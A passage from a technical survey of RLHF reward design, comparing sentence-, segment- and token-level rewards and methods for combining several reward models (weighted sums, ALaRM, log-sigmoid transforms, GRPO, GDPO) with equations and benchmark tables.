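When these rewards are added up over all $n$ sentences, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j = (p_0 - p_1) + (p_1 - p_2) + \dots + (p_{n-1} - p_n) = p_0 - p_n = (1 - p_n) + (p_0 - 1)$$

The term $1 - p_n$ is the holistic reward. The term $p_0 - 1$ depends only on the score before the policy writes anything, so it is the same for every output to a given prompt. The two schemes therefore rank those outputs identically and differ only in where in the text they place the reward.

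Suppose $p_0$ is 0, the second of three sentences contains an insult, and the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.4 after the third. The sentences get rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.2, which add up to −0.4, while the holistic reward is 0.6. The large penalty falls on the sentence with the insult. The last sentence gets +0.2 for diluting the insult, which may be too high.

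This makes detoxification a fairly clean test of placement, and the sentence-level reward reduced toxicity in fewer training steps than the holistic reward. The test is imperfect because Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately. They chose settings that made the two policies about equally fluent, which meant a KL weight of 0.1 for sentence-level rewards and 0.3 for the holistic reward.

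### Dense rewards without marked errors

Few datasets mark individual errors. Most record only which of two responses people preferred, but a reward model can still learn from them to score each segment, so rewards can be placed throughout the text and not only at the end. The Bradley-Terry loss requires only one score per response, which a formula can compute from the segment scores. Training adjusts the segment scores until the combined score predicts people's choices. Over thousands of comparisons, the kinds of sentence that tend to appear in preferred responses come to score higher.

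Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, apply this idea to sentences. A segmentation model, SaT, first finds the sentence boundaries, since full stops are a poor guide in text with decimals or code. The reward model then scores the response as it stands at the end of each sentence, and the reward for sentence $c_i$ is the change since the previous boundary:

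$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

This is the same subtraction as in the detoxification reward. If the combined score were the plain sum of these differences, the intermediate scores would cancel again, leaving $r(x,y) - r(x)$. Because $r(x)$ is the same for both responses in a comparison, it would drop out of the loss, and the result would be an ordinary response-level reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by using a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i\,\hat r(c_i)$, with unequal weights. The model learns the weights through an attention mechanism designed to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response. During reinforcement learning, each weighted reward is placed on the last token of its sentence.

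Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, use shorter segments, which they find with the language model itself. The next token is usually easier to predict in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, so they start a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds 1.75. (If they used natural logarithms, that is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens.) The reward model scores each segment given the text before it, and the response's score is the average of its segment scores.

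These segment scores go through two more steps before PPO uses them. The first is to put them on a standard scale, which makes training more stable. With one reward per response, developers can subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but segment rewards vary systematically with their position in the response. Yin and colleagues therefore fit the mean and standard deviation as linear functions of the logarithm of the segment's relative position, and use the fitted values to normalize each reward. They then divide the reward equally among the segment's tokens instead of leaving it all on the last one.

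Both steps made a large difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language model judges the responses. The full method had a length-corrected win rate of 31.05%. Without rescaling, the rate fell to 19.64%, about where the model had been before reinforcement learning. Placing the whole reward on the segment's last token, as Wu and colleagues do, lowered the rate to 25.98% and made responses longer. But the results for last-token placement were mixed, since it scored 39.1% on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the full method scored 34.0%.

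### Did the denser rewards help?

Qiu and colleagues trained their reward models on 64,000 comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate on average than a response-level model trained on the same data. The gain was largest on reasoning.

The benefit to the policy is less certain. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with sentence rewards beat one trained with response-level rewards in 58.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but correcting for length lowered its win rate to 51.4%. With 805 prompts, a lead that small could easily be due to chance. Against a policy trained with token-level rewards, the same correction raised the sentence-reward model's win rate from 53.4% to 62.8%.

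Yin and colleagues compared four densities on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

| One reward per | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 18.89% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
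| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Entropy-based segments did best on both benchmarks, including with two other starting models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 30.4%, compared with 18.7% for one reward per response.

Sentence rewards did slightly worse than a single reward on AlpacaEval, as the sentence row shows, which seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, but the two papers tested different things. Yin and colleagues also ended "sentences" at commas and colons, which makes them more like the sub-sentences of QA-Feedback, and they averaged the raw scores. When Qiu and colleagues took a plain average of raw scores, their sentence-level model also did worse than the response-level one. How the reward model combines the segment scores may therefore matter as much as where it divides the text.

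Both groups also tested the effect of reward placement separately from the quality of the reward model. They kept the segment-trained reward model but gave the policy only its combined score, at the end of the response. In Yin and colleagues' test, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.05% to 27.15%, almost exactly the result with an ordinary reward model, so most of the gain in their Phi-3-mini experiment seems to come from placement. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the policy trained with sentence rewards beat the one trained with the combined score in 53.4% of comparisons, after correction for length.

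The reverse combination, an ordinary reward model applied at intermediate points, performed badly. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it produced short responses and a win rate of 14.39%, lower than before training. Qiu and colleagues' policy beat one trained in the equivalent way 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after correction for length. A reward model trained only on complete responses is unreliable on unfinished ones. Perspective presumably avoids this problem because it is easier to judge whether a fragment is toxic than whether half an answer is good.

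### Dividing a finished score

*S2T-RLHF* avoids the problem of scoring unfinished responses by using an ordinary, unmodified reward model to score only complete ones. It then works out how much of the score to assign to each sentence and token.

1. The program deletes one word from a sentence, puts the altered sentence back into the response, and has the reward model score the whole response again. It does this up to three times for each sentence.
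2. From the changes in score and in the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), a regression estimates an influence vector for the sentence. The vector shows which changes in meaning affect the score, and how strongly.
3. A formula borrowed from bargaining theory converts these vectors into the sentence shares $\omega_s$. If the vectors of different sentences are at right angles to one another, each share is proportional to the length of the vector.
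4. Within each sentence, a small network that trains alongside the policy divides the share among the tokens.

In principle each token then has its own reward. In practice the method computes one advantage $A$ for the whole response, as usual, and rescales it for each token:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\rho) + \rho\,\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\rho$ sets how strongly the shares affect the update, and the clipping prevents extreme values. With $\rho = 0.5$, a token with twice the average share has its update multiplied by 1.5, unless the clipping reduces it. Because the multiplier is never negative, every token is updated in the same direction as the response.

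This design has a weakness at step 3. A vector's length is never negative, so when the vectors are at right angles, a sentence that lowers the score gets as large a share as one that raises it by the same amount. If a response scores well despite a false sentence that lowers its score, the update may reinforce that sentence more than the harmless ones around it.

The method nevertheless improved on ordinary RLHF in the paper's tests. With Gemma-2-9B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it won 53.0% of comparisons, lost 36.5% and tied the rest. It also beat a version that divided the score only among sentences, by 54.5% to 35.4%, and one that refined it only among tokens, by 48.6% to 41.6%. The narrower margin over the token-only version fits a little awkwardly with the paper's argument that sentences are the natural unit for rewards. The sentence shares seem to have contributed more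 to stable training than to the quality of the final text. With the extra scoring in step 1, each training step took 81.5% longer than with ordinary RLHF.

### When segments are too small

Rewarding every token can be too fine-grained, because a token is often only part of a word. Yin and colleagues give "Brit" and "cod" as examples from Llama 3.1's vocabulary. A fragment's contribution depends on the tokens that follow, but a reward model that processes text from left to right scores the fragment without them. In one example from Yin and colleagues, an answer about earthquakes repeats a sentence several times. The segment-level model gives the repetitions consistently low rewards, while the token-level model gives high rewards to some of the tokens in them.

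Their results also got worse when they lowered the entropy cutoff to 1.5, which cuts the text into shorter pieces. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 worked much better, with segments that averaged 10 to 22 tokens. (The paper equates this with 3 to 7 words, which seems too few.)

Small segments can also make training unstable. An ordinary reward model's score is a noisy estimate of what people prefer, and concentrating the score on a few tokens concentrates the noise too. *S2T-RLHF* compares its method with two earlier token-level methods in a single illustrative run at an aggressively high learning rate. ABC divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, and SCAR divides it according to an estimate of each token's marginal contribution. With both, the policy kept moving away from its starting point while its reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. The *S2T-RLHF*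 method remained stable, which the paper attributes to the sentence-level shares and the clipping.

Token-level rewards sometimes work better than a single reward. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3, they raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 18.7% to 26.0%, more than half the gain from entropy-based segments. On Phi-3-mini, however, they lowered it from 31.3% to 27.2%.

### Finer placement does not separate the aspects

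All three methods learn only from people's overall preferences. They can indicate that a sentence made a response better or worse, but not whether the problem was a falsehood or a digression. Suppose a sentence-level reward model gives −0.4 both to the false sentence about yellow pigments and to the irrelevant one about visitors. The policy will learn to avoid both. A developer who minds falsehoods much more than digressions can't weight the two errors separately, because each sentence has only one score.

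Finer placement also cannot make up for what the annotators missed. If a reward model has learned from them to favour confident falsehoods, denser rewards will reinforce the sentences that contain them. *S2T-RLHF* acknowledges that dividing a score cannot correct a bias in the reward model that produced it.

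## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

Several reward models can each score a different aspect of the same answer, but the optimiser needs those scores combined into one reward per token for PPO, or one advantage per response for GRPO. Wu and colleagues use a weighted sum, which is still the usual method. It is easy to compute, but the size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect. Researchers have proposed several alternatives since 2024.

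### How weights change behaviour

Suppose the policy could add a sentence to its answer that is true but irrelevant, with one comma in the middle. The factuality model scores the sentence +1, and the relevance model scores each of its two sub-sentences −1. With a factuality weight of 0.5 and a relevance weight of $w$, the sentence earns

$$0.5(+1) + w(-1) + w(-1) = 0.5 - 2w$$

A false but relevant sentence with the same structure gets the opposite reward, $2w - 0.5$. Wu and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in $w$, with the completeness weight fixed at 0.3. The table shows these rewards alongside the policies' test-set results.

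| Relevance weight | True but irrelevant sentence earns | False but relevant sentence earns | Average answer length (tokens) | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 74.92 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 98.66 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 109.63 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

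At a weight of 0.4, the irrelevant sentence receives a total reward of -0.3. At 0.2 it receives 0.1, so adding true but irrelevant text starts to increase the reward. Answers at 0.2 were almost 50% longer than answers at 0.4, but most of that growth came between 0.4 and 0.3, where the two-part sentence still has a negative reward. Without the comma, the sentence would receive a positive reward at all three weights. This arithmetic is only an illustration, since it leaves out the KL penalty and the completeness reward, which an extra sentence may raise.

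Factuality rose as the relevance weight fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that a high relevance weight discourages the policy from using the passages, which leads to more errors. Another possible cause is that, at a relevance weight of 0.4, a false sentence that addresses the question still earns 0.3 after the factuality penalty (third column).

The same reward models that trained the policies produced the scores in the last three columns, so the scores show which rewards each policy followed, but readers might judge the answers differently. As a check, the researchers read the answers to 30 random questions. For 24 of them, the short answer was more relevant and the long one was more factual and complete. Word overlap with the human-written reference answers (ROUGE) was highest at the middle setting, but only by about one point.

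### Rewards that compete

Relevance and completeness trade off against each other, as precision and recall do in a search engine. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. The factuality reward rose throughout. Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and scored the resulting policies on the development set to see what each reward contributed.

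| Rewards used in training | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 96.69 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 101.76 |
| All but relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179.31 |
| All but factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78.08 |
| All but completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 93.92 |

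Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and answers grew to 179.31 tokens. The completeness score nearly tripled, but ROUGE fell from 44.29 to 38.52, so the answers were less similar to those people wrote. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made up many facts. Removing the completeness reward did the least harm. The answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information. The factuality reward probably made up for some of the loss, since it increases with every additional true sentence.

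Each reward therefore blocks a shortcut that the others leave open, if its weight is large enough. Even then, a weighted sum lets a high score on one aspect make up for a low score on another.

### Adding an aspect only to good answers

One alternative is to ignore the separate aspects until an answer is good overall. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, start from a holistic reward $R_{\text{hol}}$ and add an aspect reward only when $R_{\text{hol}}$ passes a threshold $\tau$. Apart from a weight on the holistic reward, the rule is

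$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{hol}}(y) & \text{if } R_{\text{hol}}(y) < \tau \\[4pt] R_{\text{hol}}(y) + \sum_j \sigma\big(R_{\text{asp}}(y,j)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{asp}}(y,j)$ is the aspect score of segment $j$ and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. It makes every aspect score positive, so an answer above the threshold always earns more in total than one below it. If the factuality model returns +1 and −1, as it does in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, these become 0.73 and 0.27. A false sentence in a good answer then earns less than a true one, but more than no sentence at all.

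Lai and colleagues also use fewer aspects. They reason that aspects which conflict with the holistic reward make the training signal less stable, so they select the one that agrees with it most:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to each training question. For one it always picks the most likely next token, and for the other it samples at random.
2. The holistic reward model and each candidate aspect say which answer is better.
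3. The aspect that disagrees with the holistic reward in the smallest share of pairs wins.

For question answering, the candidates were the three aspects of QA-Feedback and the length of the answer, and factuality disagreed least with the holistic reward. A drawback of this test is that frequent disagreement may mean an aspect captures errors the holistic reward misses, which are the errors where a separate reward would be most useful.

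The question-answering experiment reused the QA-Feedback data, the T5-large policy and the aspect reward models. The holistic reward came from UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model, and about 30% of sampled answers passed its threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed. Each win rate in the table is a method's average against the other three.

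| Training reward | Mean holistic reward | Sentences free of factual errors | Average length (tokens) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic only | 0.608 | 73.6% | 87.8 | 43.1% |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 75.2% | 116.8 | 53.4% |
| Plain sum of the two | 0.598 | 73.8% | 98.5 | 49.4% |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 75.2% | 97.6 | 54.1% |

ALaRM clearly improved on the holistic reward alone, winning 59.1% of their direct comparisons. It won 54.0% against the plain sum, but that figure varied by about 6 points across three training runs. It won 49.2% against factuality alone, so the judge's verdicts give little reason to prefer the threshold rule to a single well-chosen aspect. A better reason to prefer ALaRM is that it matched the factuality of the policy trained on factuality alone, with shorter answers and a much higher holistic reward.

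The selection test was only partly successful. When Lai and colleagues used each candidate reward in ALaRM in turn, completeness and length, which the test had rejected, had average win rates of only about 45%. But relevance, which the test had also rejected, reached 55.4%, slightly above the 54.7% for factuality.

ALaRM brought small gains in translating European Parliament proceedings from Spanish into English. For this task, the test selected a grammar checker as the aspect reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred ALaRM to the holistic reward in 51.0% of valid comparisons, to the plain sum in 52.0% and to the grammar reward alone in 52.2%. The first two margins are smaller than the variation between runs. The average grammar error rate was 1.203% both with ALaRM and with the holistic reward alone, so adding the grammar reward did not reduce it.

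### Rewarding answers that are good in every respect

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. They begin with the goal of training. The policy should write as the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, but favour responses that people would call good:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

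A standard result says that if the reward is $u$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. The two expressions match if $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, whose score is $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference, and the reward becomes

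$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

With several aspects, the policy maximises the sum of these transformed rewards. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every aspect, but only if the judgements on different aspects are independent given the prompt and the response.

The paper works through an example with two aspects. Response A has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each. Response B has a 0.45 chance on one aspect and a 0.99 chance on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores, relative to the reference, are

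$$\text{A:}\quad 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad -0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39$$

A plain sum therefore scores A and B equally. After the transformation, A scores $\log(0.9 \times 0.9) = -0.21$ and B scores $\log(0.45 \times 0.99) = -0.81$. With $\beta = 1$, training favours A over B by a factor of about 1.8.

The difference arises because the transformation in effect gives each aspect a weight that shrinks as the response gets better at it. If a response has probability $p$ of beating the reference on an aspect, a small increase in its raw score raises the transformed reward by $1-p$ times as much. For response B, this multiplier is 0.55 on the weak aspect and 0.01 on the strong one. This should also discourage reward hacking, since a policy gains little by pushing an already high score into a range where the reward model is unreliable.

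The reference scores control how much each reward matters, as weights do in an ordinary sum. If the reference for harmlessness is low, that reward levels off early and training focuses on helpfulness. In their combined experiment, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference so that a quarter of the starting model's responses score above it.

They trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum produced more successes however far the policy had moved from its starting point, and each response's two scores were closer together. The advantage was largest for policies that had moved far, where reward hacking affected the weighted sum most.

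Both parts of the formula matter. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without the reference made results worse. A Bradley-Terry model learns only differences between responses to the same prompt, so a good response to one prompt and a poor response to another may both get a raw score of zero.

Wang and colleagues scored whole responses, but their reasoning also applies to classifiers such as the factuality model, for which the reward would be the log-probability that a sentence has no error. This reward would retain the model's confidence, which the +1 and −1 labels discard. But the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an additional sentence could not raise the total. A developer who used such rewards for each sentence would probably need a stronger completeness reward to keep answers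 from becoming too short.

### Normalising each reward before adding

With GRPO, a weighted sum contains a second set of weights that nobody chose. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, show this by writing each reward as its group mean $\mu_k$ plus its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ times a standardised score $z_k$:

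$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k \mu_k + \sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the first term. The effective weight of reward $k$ is then $w_k \sigma_k$, so with equal $w_k$, a reward that varies more has more influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

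Ichihara and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy and the other its readability, and the readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese.

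Their remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of response $i$ on aspect $k$, and the original version uses equal weights. The translation policy then improved slightly on both rewards. GPT-4o-mini preferred it to the starting model in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO policy.

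*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed. The paper starts from a different problem, which it illustrates with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one case, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, for totals of 0 and 1. In the other case, the first response again earns neither and the second earns both, for totals of 0 and 2.

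If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by $G-1$, as the paper does). The GRPO advantages are $-0.5/0.71 = -0.71$ and $+0.71$. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, to 1 and 1.41, so the advantages are still $-0.71$ and $+0.71$, and the response that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as the one that earned only one in the first case.

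| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO, before rescaling the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GDPO standardises the two rewards separately. In the first case, one reward contributes ±0.71 and the other contributes nothing because it is the same for both responses. In the second case, both contribute. The third column shows that GRPO also produces different values for the two cases if it skips dividing by the standard deviation, but in a tool-calling experiment, the model trained that way never learned the required output format.

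*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO also can't distinguish responses that have the same weighted total but different individual rewards. Suppose the policy writes four answers about autumn leaves. One is accurate but irrelevant, two are relevant but inaccurate, and one is neither accurate nor relevant. If each quality earns one point, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the accurate answer and 0.37 to each of the relevant ones, because accuracy was rarer in this group. But a rarer quality isn't necessarily more important, so GDPO also contains a weighting that nobody chose.

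GDPO also does not separate every such case. Liu and colleagues state that it produces non-zero advantages for a group of three responses in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### What GDPO improved

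Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks:

- For tool calling, one reward checked whether the policy called the right tools with the right inputs, and the other checked the output format. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. On a 3-billion-parameter model the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points.
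- For mathematics, the rewards were a correct final answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy from 23.1% to 29.4% for the smallest of three models and by 2 to 3 points for the other two. It also produced fewer overlong responses.
- For programming, with rewards for passing tests, for brevity and for running without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO but had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

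GRPO was more accurate than GDPO on four of the fifteen combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, although the paper describes GDPO as consistently better. In all three tasks, a program could check the result, and each response received one score per reward. The experiments therefore don't show whether GDPO helps with long prose, or how it would work with rewards for separate sentences.

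Bai and colleagues come closer to that setting. They trained LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general writing. The writing task combined a rubric reward, a preference model's score and a length reward. They found two weaknesses in GDPO. If most responses in a group score alike and one stands out, standardising can give that response most of the advantage, so it determines most of the update. And if two rewards measure much the same thing, adding them counts it twice.

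Bai and colleagues handle outliers by ranking the responses on each reward, compressing large gaps between neighbours and mapping the result onto a bell curve. They then remove the correlations between rewards with a matrix transformation called whitening, and add the rewards together. By their measure, two rewards with correlation $\rho$ carry $1/(1+|\rho|)$ as much information as two independent rewards. At a correlation of 0.9, which is within the range that *Apertus 1.5* found between its four aspects, that fraction is 53%, so the second score adds very little. They report that writing and instruction following improved, while results on reasoning and programming remained broadly competitive.

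*CorrGRPO* (2026) makes a smaller change. It still sums the rewards, but adjusts the standard deviation that GRPO divides by to account for correlations between rewards and to keep large differences in scale from dominating. The tests covered programming, tool calling and the security of AI agents.

### When one reward is easier than another

A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity can give brevity a lower weight, but the reduction may have to be large to have much effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the brevity weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses that were too long by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by about one point under GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

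The length reward was much easier to earn. The smallest model learned to keep almost all its training responses within the limit in about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped while it did so. GRPO's formula suggests why the weight had so little effect. When a problem is so hard that every response in the group is wrong, the correctness reward is the same for all of them and drops out. Only the length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is left, and its weight appears both above and below the line:

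$$A_i = \frac{w\,r_{\text{len},i} - w\,\text{mean}(r_{\text{len}})}{w\,\text{std}(r_{\text{len}})} = \frac{r_{\text{len},i} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{len}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{len}})}$$

The weight cancels, so on hard problems a length weight of 0.25 pushes the policy toward brevity as strongly as a weight of 1. Raising the correctness weight doesn't help either, because the answers don't differ in correctness. GDPO applies the weight after standardising, so the weight doesn't cancel in this way, but the length reward is still the only one that affects training on those problems.

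A conditional reward avoids this by paying for brevity only when the answer is correct. With equal weights, the totals are as follows.

| | Correct and short | Correct but long | Wrong but short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Length reward only if correct | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. The conditional reward gives the short wrong answer nothing, and a group of wrong answers produces no update. On AIME, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the model before training. It also raised the share of responses that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%, though this was still far below the 85.6% before training. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses were too long. The length weight also became more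 useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses.

Conditioning requires the developer to know in advance which reward is easier, which isn't always obvious. In a tool-calling experiment with equal weights, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing, so it adjusts the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) similarly extends GDPO by moving weight away from rewards the policy has already mastered.

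*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning projects, reports less favourable results for GDPO. Four variants failed to beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one score and counted secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. The book attributes this to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal, and recommends making the other rewards conditional on correctness. These were not controlled comparisons. One variant was unstable or crashed, and another ran out of memory at about step 213. That variant had learned nothing by then, even though it used conditional rewards.

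Long-form answers seldom have a single test of correctness, but a rubric can set conditions that an answer must meet to earn a reward. In the writing task of Bai and colleagues, a response that fails any essential criterion gets a rubric reward of 0, however many other criteria it meets. The answer about autumn leaves omits the explanation of red leaves, which its rubric lists as essential, so its reward would drop from 0.28 to 0, regardless of its relevance and style. But if every answer in a group omitted that explanation, all of them would score 0, and the rubric would not train the policy to prefer the one that got everything else right.

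## Does it beat a single reward on detoxification and question answering?

Wu and colleagues published two experiments in June 2023. They trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write less toxic text, and T5-large to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, and their outputs were short, at most 48 tokens in the first experiment and about 100 on average in the second. Fine-grained rewards beat a holistic reward by a wide margin on toxicity. On question answering, they reduced particular kinds of error. People preferred the resulting answers overall, but by a margin too small to rule out chance.

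### Detoxification

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. Two policies learned to continue these prompts with Perspective's scores as the reward. One received a single score for the whole continuation, and the other received a score after each sentence.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt from each policy, kept the highest toxicity score and averaged these scores over all prompts. This measure reflects a policy's worst output more than its typical one. They estimated fluency by the text's perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, which predicts the text token by token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity suggests more natural text. All scores are averages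 over three runs.

| System | Toxicity (worst of four) | Perplexity | Diversity (distinct three-word sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.922 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

GeDi and DExperts, then the state of the art, steer GPT-2's choice of tokens as it generates text instead of retraining it. They made the text less toxic but much less fluent. The holistic reward cut toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity by 23%. Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by only 2%. A model can also get a low perplexity by repeating itself, but the last column shows no sign of repetition.

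The policy trained on sentence rewards used a KL weight of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, while the policy trained on the holistic reward used 0.3 and 0.99. A lower KL weight lets a policy move further from GPT-2, so it could lower toxicity regardless of where the rewards were placed. In the tuning runs, higher KL weights were associated with lower perplexity and higher toxicity.

But the lighter penalty should also have reduced the sentence-reward policy's fluency, yet that policy was the more fluent of the two. With a KL weight of 0.1, the holistic policy would probably have become less toxic but even less fluent. The KL weight alone is therefore a poor explanation for why the sentence-reward policy was both less toxic and more fluent. A contribution from $\lambda$ is harder to rule out, because Wu and colleagues report no run in which only the placement of the reward differs.

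A bigger worry is that Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores. A policy that had learned to phrase insults in ways Perspective misses would score as well as one that had stopped insulting people, and Wu and colleagues did not have people rate the continuations. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) avoided this problem by training its own classifier on a public set of toxic and harmless comments. It used that classifier to reward GPT-2 large token by token, and used Perspective only to score the results. The paper reports less toxic text than other reinforcement learning methods produced. Those methods differ from it in more than reward density, so the result supports the general idea but does not repeat the original comparison.

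The absolute scores are of little use for comparison with results outside the original table. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) points out that Perspective's scores can change over time, and it uses the worst of 25 continuations instead of the worst of four.

### Why did toxicity fall faster?

During training, toxicity fell much sooner with sentence rewards than with the holistic reward, while perplexity stayed low. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the sentence reward locates the toxic content.

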